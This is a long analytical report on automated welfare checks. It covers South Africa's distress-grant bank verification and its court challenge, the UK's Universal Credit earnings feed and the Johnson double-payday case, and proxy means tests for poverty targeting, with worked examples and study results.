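Howson and colleagues work for the Institute for Economic Justice, which is a party to the court case and has an interest in the result. They surveyed adults in the grant's age range who were living below the upper-bound poverty line (the official cost of food and other basics) and had missed the grant in at least one month between December 2023 and February 2024. Of 1,080 valid responses, 900 met these conditions. The researchers also interviewed 58 people in North West province and in and around Durban.

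Most respondents (638) came through online advertising, mainly on Facebook. Another 150 came through two campaign groups, Black Sash and #PayTheGrants, and researchers surveyed 112 in person. The questionnaire included SASSA's own questions and clearer ones, so the researchers could judge for themselves who had qualified. In an average month, 76% of the sample qualified.

The study set SASSA's reasons for refusal against what respondents reported about themselves:

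| SASSA's reason | Average refusals a month | Share of refusals | What respondents reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other source of income found | 220 | 71.0% | 24.1% had means above the limit |
| Identity check failed | 33 | 10.6% | 2.5% had no valid identity document |
| Registered with the UIF | 19 | 6.0% | 3.3% received more than R624 from it |
| Registered for student aid | 13 | 4.2% | 0%, inferred from answers about income |
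| Already receives a SASSA grant | 6 | 1.9% | 1.7% received a grant that would disqualify them |
| Owes SASSA money | 4 | 1.3% | No data |

The 71% and 24.1% figures can't be compared directly because they describe different groups. The 71% is a share of refusals, while the 24.1% is a share of all 900 respondents, or about 217 people. SASSA refused about 220 people a month for having other income, so on those two counts alone, it could have refused almost exactly the right people.

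Other results in the study show that it did not. SASSA did not approve 361 of the respondents who had applied in any of the three months, although by their own account they qualified in all three. It also approved, on average, 58 a month of the 217 people whose means were over the limit. If the respondents answered accurately, the check wrongly excluded some people and wrongly included others.

Applicants' answers were another cause, besides the bank check. About 40% of those 361 people had answered one of SASSA's own questions in a way that made them look ineligible. Across the survey, 37 people who otherwise qualified said they lived in a government-funded institution, but most of them meant public housing, and only one described a care home. A clerk at a counter could have cleared up the misunderstanding by asking one more question.

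The researchers also asked people who had failed the bank check, despite having means below the limit, what money had entered their accounts. They sorted the answers into 230 entries:

- Occasional help from partners, relatives or friends made up 109 (47%).
- Money received for someone else made up 51 (22%).
- Paid work of unknown value made up 29 (13%), so some of these refusals may have been correct.
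- Gifts made up 10 (4%).
- Loans made up 5 (2%).

Loans were therefore a small part of the problem in this sample, though some people may have described a loan from a relative as help. One respondent's mother sewed clothes for church members and sometimes took payment through her child's account. Another respondent had borrowed from a moneylender to buy food for Christmas.

The survey cannot give a national error rate, because the researchers chose people who had already missed a payment. They also did not verify respondents' answers. The study tested income and support separately against the limit, so someone with R400 of each could count as eligible, though the researchers expected few such cases. Women made up 68% of the sample but 54% of applicants, and 27% of respondents had a tertiary qualification, compared with 5.5% of applicants. The sample probably included too few people without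 internet access, so the study may understate how many never manage to apply.

National figures also suggest that many eligible people are excluded. Researchers have estimated that 16 to 17 million people qualify, while SASSA approved an average of 8.6 million a month between April and July 2024. At least one of those estimates is based on a 2014-15 household survey, adjusted for later changes, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

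### Appeals that repeated the same checks

Under the regulations, people decide these appeals. The Minister of Social Development must appoint as many members to an independent tribunal as the work needs. But the regulations also bar an appellant from submitting "any evidence or information" that SASSA did not have at the time of the application.

The application form has no space to explain a deposit. A woman whose uncle lent her R700 could not mention the loan when she applied, and so could not mention it on appeal. Howson and colleagues describe the appeal process as, in practice, running the same automated bank and database checks again. The bank would add up the same deposits and reach the same total.

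Even an official who wanted to help had little information. Van Vrede said that the banks sent back a file showing that a person had received more than R624. If so, the agency knew that the total was too high but not which deposits made it up. The appellant had the evidence that could distinguish a loan from a wage, such as a full bank statement or a message from the uncle, but was not allowed to submit it.

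In the grant's early days, SASSA's call centre passed disputed results to the agency's IT staff, who asked the bank's IT staff whether the program had made a mistake. Van Vrede considered errors unlikely because the program only adds up deposits. He was probably right about the arithmetic, but the staff checked only the total, not whether the deposits were income.

Appeals rarely succeeded. Between June and October 2022, applicants filed roughly 0.5 to 1.5 million appeals a month against refusals for excess means, and all of them failed. In the 2023-24 financial year, 98% of 10 million appeals on all grounds failed. Of the 542 people in the survey who had appealed at least once, 32 (5.9%) had ever succeeded.

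The social development department presented the low success rate of appeals as evidence that its checks worked. Most refusals may have been right, but the success rate cannot show how accurate the checks were, because an appeal that repeats the original test will fail whether the refusal was right or wrong.

### The High Court judgment of 23 January 2025

The Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants asked the High Court in Pretoria to strike down much of the scheme. Judge Twala accepted most of their case in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025).

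| Regulation | What it provided | What the court ordered | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3(2) | Online applications only | Add "or at the offices of the Agency" | Many poor people lack smartphones, internet access or computer skills, and other grants allow applications in person |
| 1 | "Income" and "financial support", undefined | A narrow meaning for each | The state's reading counted one-off payments and money held for others |
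| 2(3)(c)(i) | Database checks | Invalid | The records were out of date and SASSA did not verify matches |
| 2(3)(c)(ii) | Bank checks | Invalid | The check ignored the purpose of a deposit |
| 6(c) | No new evidence on appeal | Delete the word "not", so that appellants may submit it | The state conceded that the appeal was too narrow |
| 5(3)(a) | Payment only while the budget lasts | Invalid | Approved people could go unpaid |
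| 2(5) and 5(1) | The R624 limit and the R370 grant | Invalid; the minister must plan increases | Both had lost value to inflation |

Under the order, income means money received regularly from work, business or investments. Financial support means other money that a person receives regularly, benefits from and has a legal right to. A R700 loan from an uncle, a burial contribution and money that belongs to someone's mother count as neither. Regular maintenance that a man owes his ex-wife for her own support would still count as financial support.

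The state argued that not counting loans and gifts as income would be expensive. Its estimate appears in the judgment both as an increase of up to R60 billion a year and as a total of R60 billion. At R4,440 per person a year, R60 billion pays for about 13.5 million people. The total is easier to believe, because adding that many people to the existing recipients would exceed every estimate of how many qualify. Twala found the costings highly speculative.

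Twala also held that the government had used the checks to keep numbers down and save money. He noted that the government accepted that 18.3 million people were under the limit but had budgeted for 10.5 million. The National Treasury maintained that the checks existed to prevent fraud and to keep out people who did not qualify. Twala agreed that a scheme of this size needs safeguards, but held that they must be fair and must not aim to exclude people who are entitled to the money.

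The state won on one point, the form's questions about gifts and other help. Twala saw nothing wrong with them because SASSA could ask about all money and then disregard what was not income. Under that approach, an official or a rule has to separate income from other money. He was wary of leaving this to officials without guidance, and criticised the regulations for giving them "unfettered discretion" when the bank and database results conflicted.

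The judgment lets applicants explain themselves at an office and bring evidence to an appeal, but it does not require a person to review each refusal. Twala warned that a better appeal alone would not be enough, because someone who needs money for food would still have to wait for the result.

### Whether people could review decisions on this scale

The government took the case to the Supreme Court of Appeal, which heard it on 25 August 2026. Herman van Eeden, representing SASSA and the social development department, said the system held about 15 million people and that replacing automation with a process requiring human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis" (GroundUp, *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*). He also argued that if the court changed the verification method, payments would stop because the department would have to redesign the programme (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant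 battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*).

Gilbert Marcus, for the Treasury, added that the changes the two groups wanted could cost R93 billion to R139 billion a year. That range depends on how much the grant and the income limit rise, so it is not an estimate of what human review would cost.

The judges pressed the state on the online-only rule. One asked why SASSA's offices could not help people who could not afford a cellphone. Marcus pointed to self-help kiosks, email assistance, community outreach and call centres. Jason Brickhill, representing the two groups, replied that SASSA had tested kiosks at only some offices. He said that in-person applications would be only for new applicants, and would give "an additional option for that minority of people who can't apply online".

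This is a good answer on applications, since SASSA could keep the online form for everyone else, but it does not fully answer the point about the monthly checks, which also cover existing recipients. If the High Court's order stands, SASSA loses both its database and its bank checks, leaving only the applicant's declaration and a questionnaire under the regulations. For other grants, SASSA relies on what applicants report, sometimes asks for documents, and audits a small number of cases at random. But the Treasury fears that without the bank check almost anyone could claim the distress grant.

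The number of reviewers SASSA would need depends on which cases they review. Brickhill told the court that SASSA received about a million appeals a month and refused 99% of them. Suppose a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each case and works 140 hours a month, and so completes 560 cases. Reviewing all 15 million people every month would take about 26,800 reviewers, which supports van Eeden's argument, but reviewing only the million appeals would take about 1,800.

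That is still a large new workforce, and appeals might increase if people had a real chance of winning. But a clear rule on loans and money held for others would prevent many refusals, and it might reduce appeals because the same person can now appeal every month over the same kind of deposit. Checking less often would also help. Under the bank contracts, SASSA tests recipients of other grants every six months. A longer interval would, however, let more people keep the grant after their income had recovered.

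The state's position on appeals also weakens the claim that human review is impossible. In the High Court, the state did not oppose a wider appeal with new evidence, which someone would have to read, and it offered that appeal as the remedy for people whom the checks wrongly excluded.

Van Eeden described a narrower remedy at the August hearing. A rejected applicant learns the reason, gets the relevant database corrected and appeals, and the tribunal checks the databases again. This could help someone with an old UIF record if the UIF corrects it in time. Twala, however, had called it absurd to make applicants responsible for the government's records. The remedy would not help the woman who borrowed R700, because her bank record is already correct.

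Brickhill cited estimates of wrongful exclusions from database errors as high as 33%. That figure probably comes from 2021 research on the earlier version of the system. He also argued that if the government wants fewer recipients for budget reasons, it should change the eligibility rules openly. He said that counting occasional help as income gives people a reason to go hungry to qualify.

The Global Center on AI Governance, which took part as a friend of the court, argued that automated decisions about survival support need personalized, understandable reasons. SASSA gives applicants the standard reason "Alternative_income_source_identified" without identifying the deposit that counted against them. Someone who received several payments in the month could not know which one to explain, even if they could submit evidence on appeal.

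### No ruling by late November 2026

The Supreme Court of Appeal reserved judgment and had not ruled by 25 November 2026, when Damons reported on a briefing to Parliament. The appeal suspends the High Court's order, so SASSA can still count loans as income and hear appeals under the old rule.

The government has extended the grant to March 2028. It has a policy for permanent income support ready, but the deputy minister, Ganief Hendricks, told Parliament that the Treasury had insisted on waiting for the court's ruling. The department still hopes to take the policy to Cabinet by the end of March 2027, unless the ruling forces changes.

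The bank checks have spread beyond the distress grant. The contracts that May describes also cover the child support, disability, foster care and old age grants. The Institute for Economic Justice accuses the Treasury of using budget conditions to push SASSA to expand the checks while the appeal is pending.

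## Britain's Universal Credit: monthly earnings data and staff who cannot correct it

Britain's Universal Credit uses much more recent earnings data than Robodebt or South Africa's distress grant. Employers report each wage to the tax authority when they pay it, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) counts it in that month's award, so there is no need to average a year's income. The award can still be badly wrong if two monthly wages fall in the same assessment period or an employer reports a wage late. Claimants often have a payslip or bank statement that proves the mistake, but the officials they deal with may be unable to act on this evidence.

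### How the department calculates an award

DWP assesses each household over a month that starts on the date of its claim. Someone who claims on the 28th has assessment periods that run from the 28th to the 27th. The department adds up the household's maximum amount, which includes a standard allowance and any extra for children, rent, childcare or caring. It then deducts 55p for every pound of take-home pay. Parents and people whose health limits their ability to work can earn a fixed sum, the work allowance, before the deduction starts. For earnings above that allowance:

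Award = maximum amount − 55% × (take-home pay − work allowance)

In *You reap what you code* (2023), the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a charity that advises on benefits and brings test cases, traced how the earnings figure reaches this formula. Every day DWP sends the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), a list of claimants who have jobs, and HMRC sends back what their employers have reported. Just after an assessment period ends, DWP's software looks up the earnings for those dates, removes duplicate reports, calculates the award and sends the amount for payment. In an ordinary month, no official has to approve the award.

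The regulations require DWP to use the earnings information it receives from HMRC during the period, and to treat earnings as nil if it receives none. DWP can depart from this rule only if it decides that a report is missing, late or wrong. An official then works out the earnings from other evidence, such as payslips.

### Two paydays in one assessment period

Suppose a single mother takes home £1,000 a month and her maximum Universal Credit amount is £1,200. Her assessment periods start on the 28th, which is also her payday, but her employer pays early if that date falls on a weekend or bank holiday. In 2023, 28 May was a Sunday, so her wage arrived on Friday 26 May. The table shows her awards if nobody corrects them, using the 55% taper rate and the 2023 work allowance of £379 for parents who get help with rent.

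| Assessment period | Paydays | Earnings counted | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 March to 27 April | 28 March | £1,000 | £858.45 |
| 28 April to 27 May | 28 April and 26 May | £2,000 | £308.45 |
| 28 May to 27 June | None | £0 | £1,200.00 |
| 28 June to 27 July | 28 June | £1,000 | £858.45 |

The larger award in June does not make up for the smaller one in May. She gets £1,508.45 over the two periods, compared with £1,716.90 over two ordinary months. The difference of £208.45 is 55% of one work allowance. She could use the allowance only once in May, although she had two wages, and in June she had no wage to set it against. If the government raises the allowance, this loss grows.

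The timing adds to the problem. DWP pays each award within seven days of the end of the period, so the £308.45 arrives by 3 June, but her next wage does not arrive until 28 June. She has to make her May wage last for most of that time, even though her job, rent and hours have not changed.

### Losing a job just after payday

Suppose the same woman gets her wage on 28 July and loses her job the next day. The July wage counts towards the period that ends on 27 August, so her award for that period is still £858.45. Her first award without any wages covers the period to 27 September and may not arrive until 4 October, more than nine weeks after she lost the job. The system is designed to work this way, and the rule is defensible because she had the July wage to live on, but she may already have spent it on rent and bills by the time she learns that no more is coming.

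A new claimant can lose much more. For example, a man without children might have no work allowance and a maximum amount of £900. He receives his final take-home pay of £1,800, including pay for unused holiday, on 28 July.

| When he claims and what the feed contains | Earnings counted in his first period | First award |
|---|---|---|
| Claims on 27 July, the day before his final pay | £1,800 | £0 |
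| Claims on 30 July; the feed dates the pay 28 July | £0 | £900 |
| Claims on 30 July; the feed dates the pay 2 August | £1,800 | £0 |

He loses £900 in the first row because he claimed promptly, and £900 in the last row because his employer's report was late. He could challenge the late report, but not the effect of claiming a day before payday.

CPAG documented a similar case from 2021. A man received more than £4,000 in final pay on 28 June, after his employer made him redundant, and claimed Universal Credit two days later. DWP counted the payment as earnings in his first assessment period and awarded him nothing.

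### The Johnson case

Four working single mothers challenged the treatment of double paydays, and their case reached the Court of Appeal as *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020). Danielle Johnson earned £472 a month as a school dinner lady. She claimed on 31 August 2017, the day before she started work, because the Jobcentre told her to apply immediately. Nobody warned her that the claim date would affect her awards for years.

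In the court's table for 2018, an employee who was paid on the last day of each month, and whose assessment period started on the same day, had no wage in four of the 12 periods. With that year's work allowance of £192 and deduction rate of 63%, losing four allowances cost the employee about £484, which is close to Johnson's estimate of £500 a year.

The awards also varied widely. Claire Woods, who worked for a county council, received £64.91 for a period with two wages and £1,281.19 for one with none. She turned down a promotion because being paid the higher wage twice in one period would have ended her award for that month. Erin Barrett, a healthcare assistant, fell about £1,800 behind with her rent and had to use a food bank.

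The women could not fix the problem themselves. Woods closed her claim to start again with new dates, but DWP linked the new claim to the old one and kept the original cycle. She would have had to go without the benefit for more than six months to get a different cycle. DWP suggested asking employers to move the payday, but Barrett and Katie Stewart had asked, and their employers refused to run a separate payroll for a few people.

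### The department's argument from automation

DWP accepted that the effect on these women was arbitrary, but argued that Universal Credit needed simple rules and a calculation that a computer could complete without an official's judgment. It said automation saved money and let awards respond quickly to changes in people's lives.

The department also said a solution would be expensive. By September 2018 the computer system had cost £1.3 billion, and officials expected to spend another £1 billion to finish it. One witness said a calculator able to change assessment periods would cost at least many hundreds of millions of pounds. Another put the minimum cost of rebuilding the calculator at about £7.35 million, not counting savings lost through delay. The gap between these estimates made it hard to know what a narrow repair would cost.

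The alternative was for staff to correct cases by hand, which would take about an hour and a half per case. The court heard that the problem might affect 85,000 claimants. Correcting one case for each claimant would take 127,500 hours, which is a year's work for about 76 people at 140 hours a month. Staff would have to repeat some of the work when people changed jobs, but the workload is manageable for a national benefit.

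The argument from automation succeeded on one point. A lower court had ruled for the women in 2019 because it read the regulations as letting DWP move a wage to the month the person earned it. Lady Justice Rose, who gave the main judgment on appeal, rejected that reading "with some reluctance". Many claimants receive commission, bonuses or lump sums for work done over several months. If every such payment needed an adjustment, officials would have to decide which month it belonged to, but Parliament had intended a computer to do the calculation.

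The women also could not rely on the rule that lets officials depart from the earnings feed, because it covers inaccurate or late information and their employers' reports were accurate and on time. DWP therefore had no legal power to correct a wrong result when the figures behind it were right. The South African woman whose loan appears correctly in her bank record has the same problem.

### Why the court found the rule irrational

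The women won because the court found it irrational for DWP not to make an exception for them. In English law this is a very high threshold: the decision must be one that no reasonable minister could have made. Several facts persuaded the judges:

- The problem was common, and anyone with a calendar could predict it.
- Claimants lost money permanently and had no practical way to avoid it.
- The loss served no policy, and it discouraged people from working although the benefit was meant to encourage work.
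- The regulations already contained exceptions for other special cases.

Rose thought the software could be changed. DWP had amended the regulations many times, apparently "without fatally upsetting the computer". She thought a program could recognise when a monthly payday coincided with the end of an assessment period and move the second of two similar wages into the next period. Meers describes the case in *Fatally upsetting the computer* as a collision between automated processes and the realities of claimants' lives.

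The department's own files supported her. In January 2012 officials had told the minister that they were working on thresholds that would prompt staff to investigate unusually large changes in earnings. They were concerned that people might arrange bonuses to get more benefit. The final scheme did not include the thresholds, but the plan shows that officials once thought the software could detect a sudden change and pass it to a person.

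The ruling is narrow. Lord Justice Underhill stressed that harsh results in individual cases do not make a rule unlawful, and that the judgment did not affect the legality of Universal Credit as a whole. The ruling does not help someone who loses a job just after payday.

### What changed after the judgment

In October 2020 the government introduced regulations that let DWP move a monthly wage to a different assessment period, according to an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. At first, staff did this by hand. Claimants had to notice the problem and ask for the change, although DWP did not tell them they could.

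Since August 2021, software has looked for possible double wages and created a task for a case manager, the official who handles the claim. DWP had planned to automate the whole process, but found that about a quarter of cases were not straightforward. For the mother in the first example, moving the 26 May wage would restore both awards to £858.45. The remedy covers only people paid monthly. Someone paid every four weeks has 13 paydays a year, so one assessment period will usually contain two.

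DWP was slower to deal with past losses. When asked about compensation in December 2020, it pointed to the new rules for future cases (StreetGuide, *Universal Credit*, 2020). A minister said that the department knew of about 1,000 affected claimants who had disputed their earnings, and that many people with two wages in one period would lose nothing because their next award would rise (the debate is on StreetGuide). The higher award does make up the loss for people without a work allowance, but parents like the four women lose part of their income permanently.

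Some claimants had to go to a tribunal. In *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2023, vLex), a judge set aside four decisions from 2020 as unlawful and told DWP to make them again. Each had set the claimant's award at zero because of a double payday, and two predated the Court of Appeal's judgment.

### What staff can do when the feed is wrong

A claimant who disagrees with the earnings figure can write in their online journal or phone DWP. An official can then raise a dispute about the feed, and the claimant can offer payslips, bank statements or an employer's letter. The law provides for a formal decision on disputed earnings, which the claimant can challenge through internal review and then appeal.

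This works only when the journal is available. The DWP took some online services offline in late November after a cyber incident (DWP, 2026). Peters (2026) reported in *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption* that Universal Credit accounts had returned by 3 December.

CPAG's cases show how the process can stall even when the claimant has good evidence.

| What was wrong | Evidence | What happened |
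|---|---|---|
| The feed dated final wages two weeks late, in the next period | A bank statement with the real date | DWP waited for information from HMRC |
| Two wages in December 2022 reduced a mother's award to zero | She offered payslips | An official raised a dispute with no timescale; nobody replied about the payslips |
| Four months of earnings appeared in one August | The employer's receipts for its reports to HMRC | DWP blamed HMRC or the employer, but HMRC's figures did not match DWP's |
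| A former employer appeared to have paid £2,555 | The employer said she was no longer on its books | She waited two months for her first payment |
| Another claimant had a large payment she never received | Bank statements | Officials accepted the mistake and paid two months together |

In the last case, staff eventually corrected the result. In the others, the frontline official could pass on the evidence but seemingly could not use it to change the award. "Decision makers", who do not usually deal with claimants, make some of the formal decisions. A frontline official who hears that a claimant's bank account is empty may therefore have to wait for a decision maker, who may in turn be waiting for HMRC.

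Staff have the power to move a second monthly wage but do not always use it. One woman had to raise the problem four or five times between spring 2022 and May 2023. The last time, DWP first told her nothing could be done. It later corrected this and referred her to another team, but her case manager could not say when she would get an answer.

In another case, the software did not create a task because the claimant had already had double wages more than once, so another pair did not count as unusual. DWP told CPAG that the case manager should have made the adjustment by hand. Claimants who repeatedly had double wages, and so most needed the check, were therefore the most likely to miss it, and a case manager who waited for an alert would not have known to act.

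These cases cannot be used to estimate how often the feed is wrong, because advisers send CPAG examples when something has gone wrong. The charity's solicitor also represented three of the four women in *Johnson*. CPAG acknowledges that the partly automated fix seems to have worked for most people with double wages. Late, missing or impossible earnings reports are harder to fix with software, because the computer may have no second source to check them against. One adviser saw an employer report a person's pay for the year so far, £12,723, as a single month's wages.

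Lord Freud, one of the benefit's architects, expected discrepancies between employers' reports and the money that reached employees. He would have preferred to take salary data from the payment system. That would probably have prevented many wrong dates and phantom wages, but two real wages would still have fallen in one assessment period.

### Choosing which claims to review

DWP also uses machine learning to choose which payments its staff examine. In 2025 its only such model in large-scale use checked new claimants' requests for advances, which are repayable sums to cover the wait for their first payment. The model flags requests with a high risk of fraud, and an official decides whether to pay.

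Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee* reports that the model put older people, disabled people and people of certain nationalities at a disadvantage. The legal charity had given evidence to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which concluded that DWP "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". Tech Monitor's *DWP fraud and error AI is still in its infancy* reports that officials admitted to MPs that there was bias but said the system was still at an early stage.

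The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs* describes the department's response. Officials said the models only guided decisions, and they promised analyses overseen by staff outside the teams that run the models. They also warned that publishing too much could help fraudsters.

In July 2025 DWP published a fairness assessment of the advances model for the year to March 2025. According to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*, the model was about three times better than a control group at identifying high-risk requests. This figure does not show how many people the model flags wrongly. If 5% of ordinary requests were high-risk, for instance, 15% of flagged requests would be, and the other 85% would be flagged wrongly. The overall figure also does not show whether wrong flags fall evenly on different groups.

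The department has since begun to apply AI to a much broader type of check, the Targeted Case Review. In these reviews, staff examine existing Universal Credit claims that may be incorrect, and they may find that a person gets too much or too little (Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*). In December 2024 a minister said that DWP did not use algorithmic risk scores to select cases for review (Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*, 2024). By November 2026 DWP was testing an AI model to select them, and said that staff would make all the decisions (IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency*, 2026).

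### Does a person make the final decision?

There is some evidence that a person reviews requests for advances that the model flags. Officials rejected about 7,000 requests over three years after the model had flagged them and a member of staff had reviewed them, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. The model directly saved less than £5 million in that time, or at most about £714 per rejected request. But the number of rejections is little help in judging how independent the officials were without the total number of requests flagged. Officials almost always agreed with the model if it flagged 7,100 requests, but they overruled it most of the time if it flagged 50,000.

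In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, what share the department upheld, and how the results differed between protected groups. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister replied that DWP does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures. This reply is compatible with the test reported a month later, because a Targeted Case Review is not in itself a fraud investigation. Without the figures, outsiders cannot check how much the models influence staff.

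The assurance also covers only part of the process. Software calculates the monthly award and sends it for payment, and a person gets involved only if the system creates a task or the claimant complains. If the new model uses the earnings feed, a wage the claimant never received could first reduce their award and then make the claim look suspicious. A reviewer who checked only the feed would see the same false wage.

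Being selected for review can harm a claimant even if the reviewer reaches the right answer. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026), a claimant describes repeated reviews by a department that knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. Having an official make the final decision does not protect someone in her position from the stress of another review. To prevent that stress, a person would have to consider her circumstances before the review began.

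## Poverty scores built from household surveys

Universal Credit depends on employers reporting each wage. In poorer countries, many people who need help work informally and have no payroll record, so governments estimate a household's living standard from things an official can see, such as its roof and appliances. The usual method is a formula called the proxy means test. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) reports that at least fifty low- and middle-income countries use it to choose who gets cash and other aid. The formula does not measure current income, so a family's score may not change when its earner stops working.

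### From a survey to a score

An agency builds the test in three steps, which Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock (2023), in *Moving targets*, describe:

1. Survey workers visit a sample of households, usually 5,000 to 20,000, and record in detail what each one spends. They also note traits such as its housing, its possessions and the schooling of its head.
2. A statistician runs a regression, which finds the weights on those traits that best predict spending.
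3. Officials collect the traits, but not the spending, from every household that might qualify. The formula gives each one a score. The agency pays households below a cutoff, or starts with the lowest score and continues until the places run out.

The equation in the second step is usually:

log(spending per person) = b₀ + b₁ × trait₁ + b₂ × trait₂ + … + error

Each b after the first is the weight on a trait. The error is the part of a household's spending that its traits do not predict. The statistician can calculate it for households in the sample, because the survey measured what they spend. Nobody has measured an applicant's spending, so the agency has to leave the error out:

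Score = b₀ + b₁ × trait₁ + b₂ × trait₂ + …

If a family suddenly loses income and its spending drops by a third, but its roof, schooling and appliances stay the same, its score stays the same too. The whole drop goes into the regression's error term. Running the regression again would not solve this, because the weight on a concrete roof averages over all the families that have one, including those that have just lost a job and those that have just had a good harvest.

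### One household before and after an illness

Suppose a formula starts at 4.00. It adds 0.30 for a concrete roof, 0.05 for each year of the head's schooling, 0.20 for a television and 0.25 for a refrigerator, and subtracts 0.10 for each member of the household. (These weights are invented.) A family of five has a concrete roof, a television and no refrigerator, and the father, who heads the household, had eight years of schooling. Their score is:

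4.00 + 0.30 + 0.40 + 0.20 − 0.50 = 4.40

The logarithm 4.40 converts to about $81 per person a month, which is above the $70 cutoff, so the family does not qualify. That is reasonable while the father is working, because the family actually spends $80 per person.

The father then falls ill and his wages stop. The family's spending falls to $50 per person, including food bought on credit from a shopkeeper.

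| Situation | Actual spending per person | Formula's estimate | Error in the equation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the illness | $80 | $81 | −0.02 | Refused |
| After the illness, with food on credit | $50 | $81 | −0.49 | Refused |
| The shopkeeper also sells them a refrigerator on credit, so that the mother can sell cold drinks | $50 | $105 | −0.74 | Refused |
| They sell the television to buy medicine instead | $50 | $67 | −0.29 | Approved, once an official records the sale |

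The formula has no term for debt, so the family's debt does not affect any of these estimates. The formula counts the refrigerator the family bought with a loan but not the loan itself, whereas South Africa's bank check can count a loan as income. The family qualifies only after it sells something it owns and someone updates its file.

A programme designed to help people who are poor for years may have good reason to ignore a short illness. But Beuermann, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Shooting a Moving Target*, point out that cash transfers often serve as insurance too, because unemployment insurance covers only formal workers. A programme with both purposes needs a way to detect a fall in income, and they warn that the score may not reflect such a fall even when the agency's data is up to date.

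### Better algorithms and better questions

R² is the share of the variation in spending between households that a formula explains. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) reports values for nine African countries, from 12% in Ethiopia to 50% in Burkina Faso. The unexplained share includes survey mistakes and lasting differences that the household traits in the formula do not capture, as well as sudden losses.

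The same study found little benefit from using a more powerful algorithm. It compared ordinary regression with XGBoost, a machine-learning method that can find more complicated patterns. XGBoost explained slightly more of the variation in four countries and slightly less in five.

The World Bank's *Poverty monitoring in crisis*, which summarises a 2026 paper by three of its staff and consultants, explains that housing, possessions and schooling barely change when living standards collapse, so no algorithm can detect the collapse from them. The researchers trained four kinds of model on one national survey and used them to estimate poverty in a later one. In Afghanistan, poverty rose from 38.3% to 54.5% between 2011-12 and 2016-17, but models without questions about things that change quickly estimated the later rate at 34% to 43%. In Uganda, poverty rose from 18.5% to 21.9% after the Covid-19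 lockdowns, but models without such questions predicted a fall.

The remedy was to ask about things that change quickly, such as whether the household had eaten meat or sugar in the past week. With these questions, ordinary regression estimated 53.3% for Afghanistan and 21.2% for Uganda.

Poverty scores built from household surveys estimate national poverty rates, and using them to choose individual households for payments is harder. People who answer a national survey gain nothing by falsely saying they ate no meat, but an applicant who knows that the answer affects a payment has a reason to say it, and an official can't easily check. Agencies could still use such questions to decide which households to visit.

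### The formula against the neighbours in Indonesia

Neighbours may know that a man is ill even if his house looks comfortable. In *Targeting the Poor*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012) tested whether neighbours choose aid recipients better than a formula does. Working with Indonesia's government, they randomly assigned 640 neighbourhoods in three provinces to one of three methods for choosing who would receive a one-time payment of 30,000 rupiah (about $3), a little more than a labourer's daily wage.

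In 209 neighbourhoods, officials went from door to door and scored every household on 49 indicators. The formulas, one for each district, had an average R² of 0.48. In 214 others, residents met and ranked everyone from richest to poorest. A facilitator held up cards with household names, asked which of two households was better off, and hung the cards in order along a string. In the remaining 217, residents ranked everyone, officials visited the households ranked poorest, and some of those were selected by formula.

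An independent company had already measured the spending of 5,753 households, so the researchers knew which ones were below a poverty line of about $2 a day, adjusted for local prices. In the table, the figures for the second and third methods are the formula's average plus the estimated difference.

| Outcome | Formula | Neighbours | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| All households wrongly paid or left out | 30% | 33% | 33% |
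| Poor households left out | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Poorest half of the poor left out | 48% | 47% | 47% |
| Households above the line that were paid | 18% | 23% | 22% |
| Written complaints per neighbourhood | 1.69 | 0.61 | 1.14 |
| Neighbourhood heads who thought the method appropriate | 57% | 94% | 76% |
| Cost per neighbourhood, including residents' time | $153 | $110 | $213 |

The formula made somewhat fewer mistakes overall, mainly because neighbours chose more households just above the poverty line. But it still missed about half of the poor, and there was no statistically significant difference between the three methods in how many poor households they left out. Errors in measuring spending may make all three seem less accurate than they were.

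The neighbours had information about spending that the formula missed. Before the experiment, the researchers had asked residents to rank one another privately. When two households had the same formula rank, residents tended to rank the one that spent more above the other.

Residents also seemed to have a different idea of poverty. They ranked widows' households about 10 percentile points poorer than other households that spent the same amount, and households with a serious illness about 4 points poorer. Rankings from the public meetings showed a similar difference for widows, but no reliable difference for illness. In both settings, households with more debt were ranked very slightly richer, perhaps because neighbours took debt as a sign that someone was willing to lend to them.

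Residents made no clear adjustment for a recent loss of income. They may still have noticed such losses, because the comparison holds spending constant, and a family whose spending had already fallen sharply would rank low anyway. The experiment shows that neighbours had useful information, but not how quickly they would learn that someone had lost a job.

Ranking also tired the neighbours. The meetings averaged 1.68 hours, and the neighbours appeared to rank the first households more accurately than the last, which could matter to a family whose card came up late.

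### How scores go out of date

A poverty score becomes less accurate if an agency keeps using old data. In the published summary of their study, Aiken and colleagues used surveys from four African countries and found that errors rose from an average of 42.4% by 1.7 percentage points for each year without an update. Programmes typically wait five to eight years between updates.

A longer preliminary version, from September 2023, adds two countries and separates the causes. Aiken and colleagues used surveys of the same households, repeated several times between 2008 and 2019. They built a formula from one round and tested it against spending in later rounds, sometimes using the households' old traits and sometimes updated ones.

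In a programme for the poorest 30% of households, 37.1% of the places went to the wrong households even when the data and weights were current, and an equal number of poor households missed out. Old household data, which the study calls data decay, added 1.85 points a year to this error rate, and old weights, or model decay, added 0.65 points. When both were old, the two effects partly offset each other and the error rate rose by about 1.7 points a year, which would bring it to about 46% after five years. The annual increase ranged from 0.8 points in Tanzania to 3.9 in Uganda.

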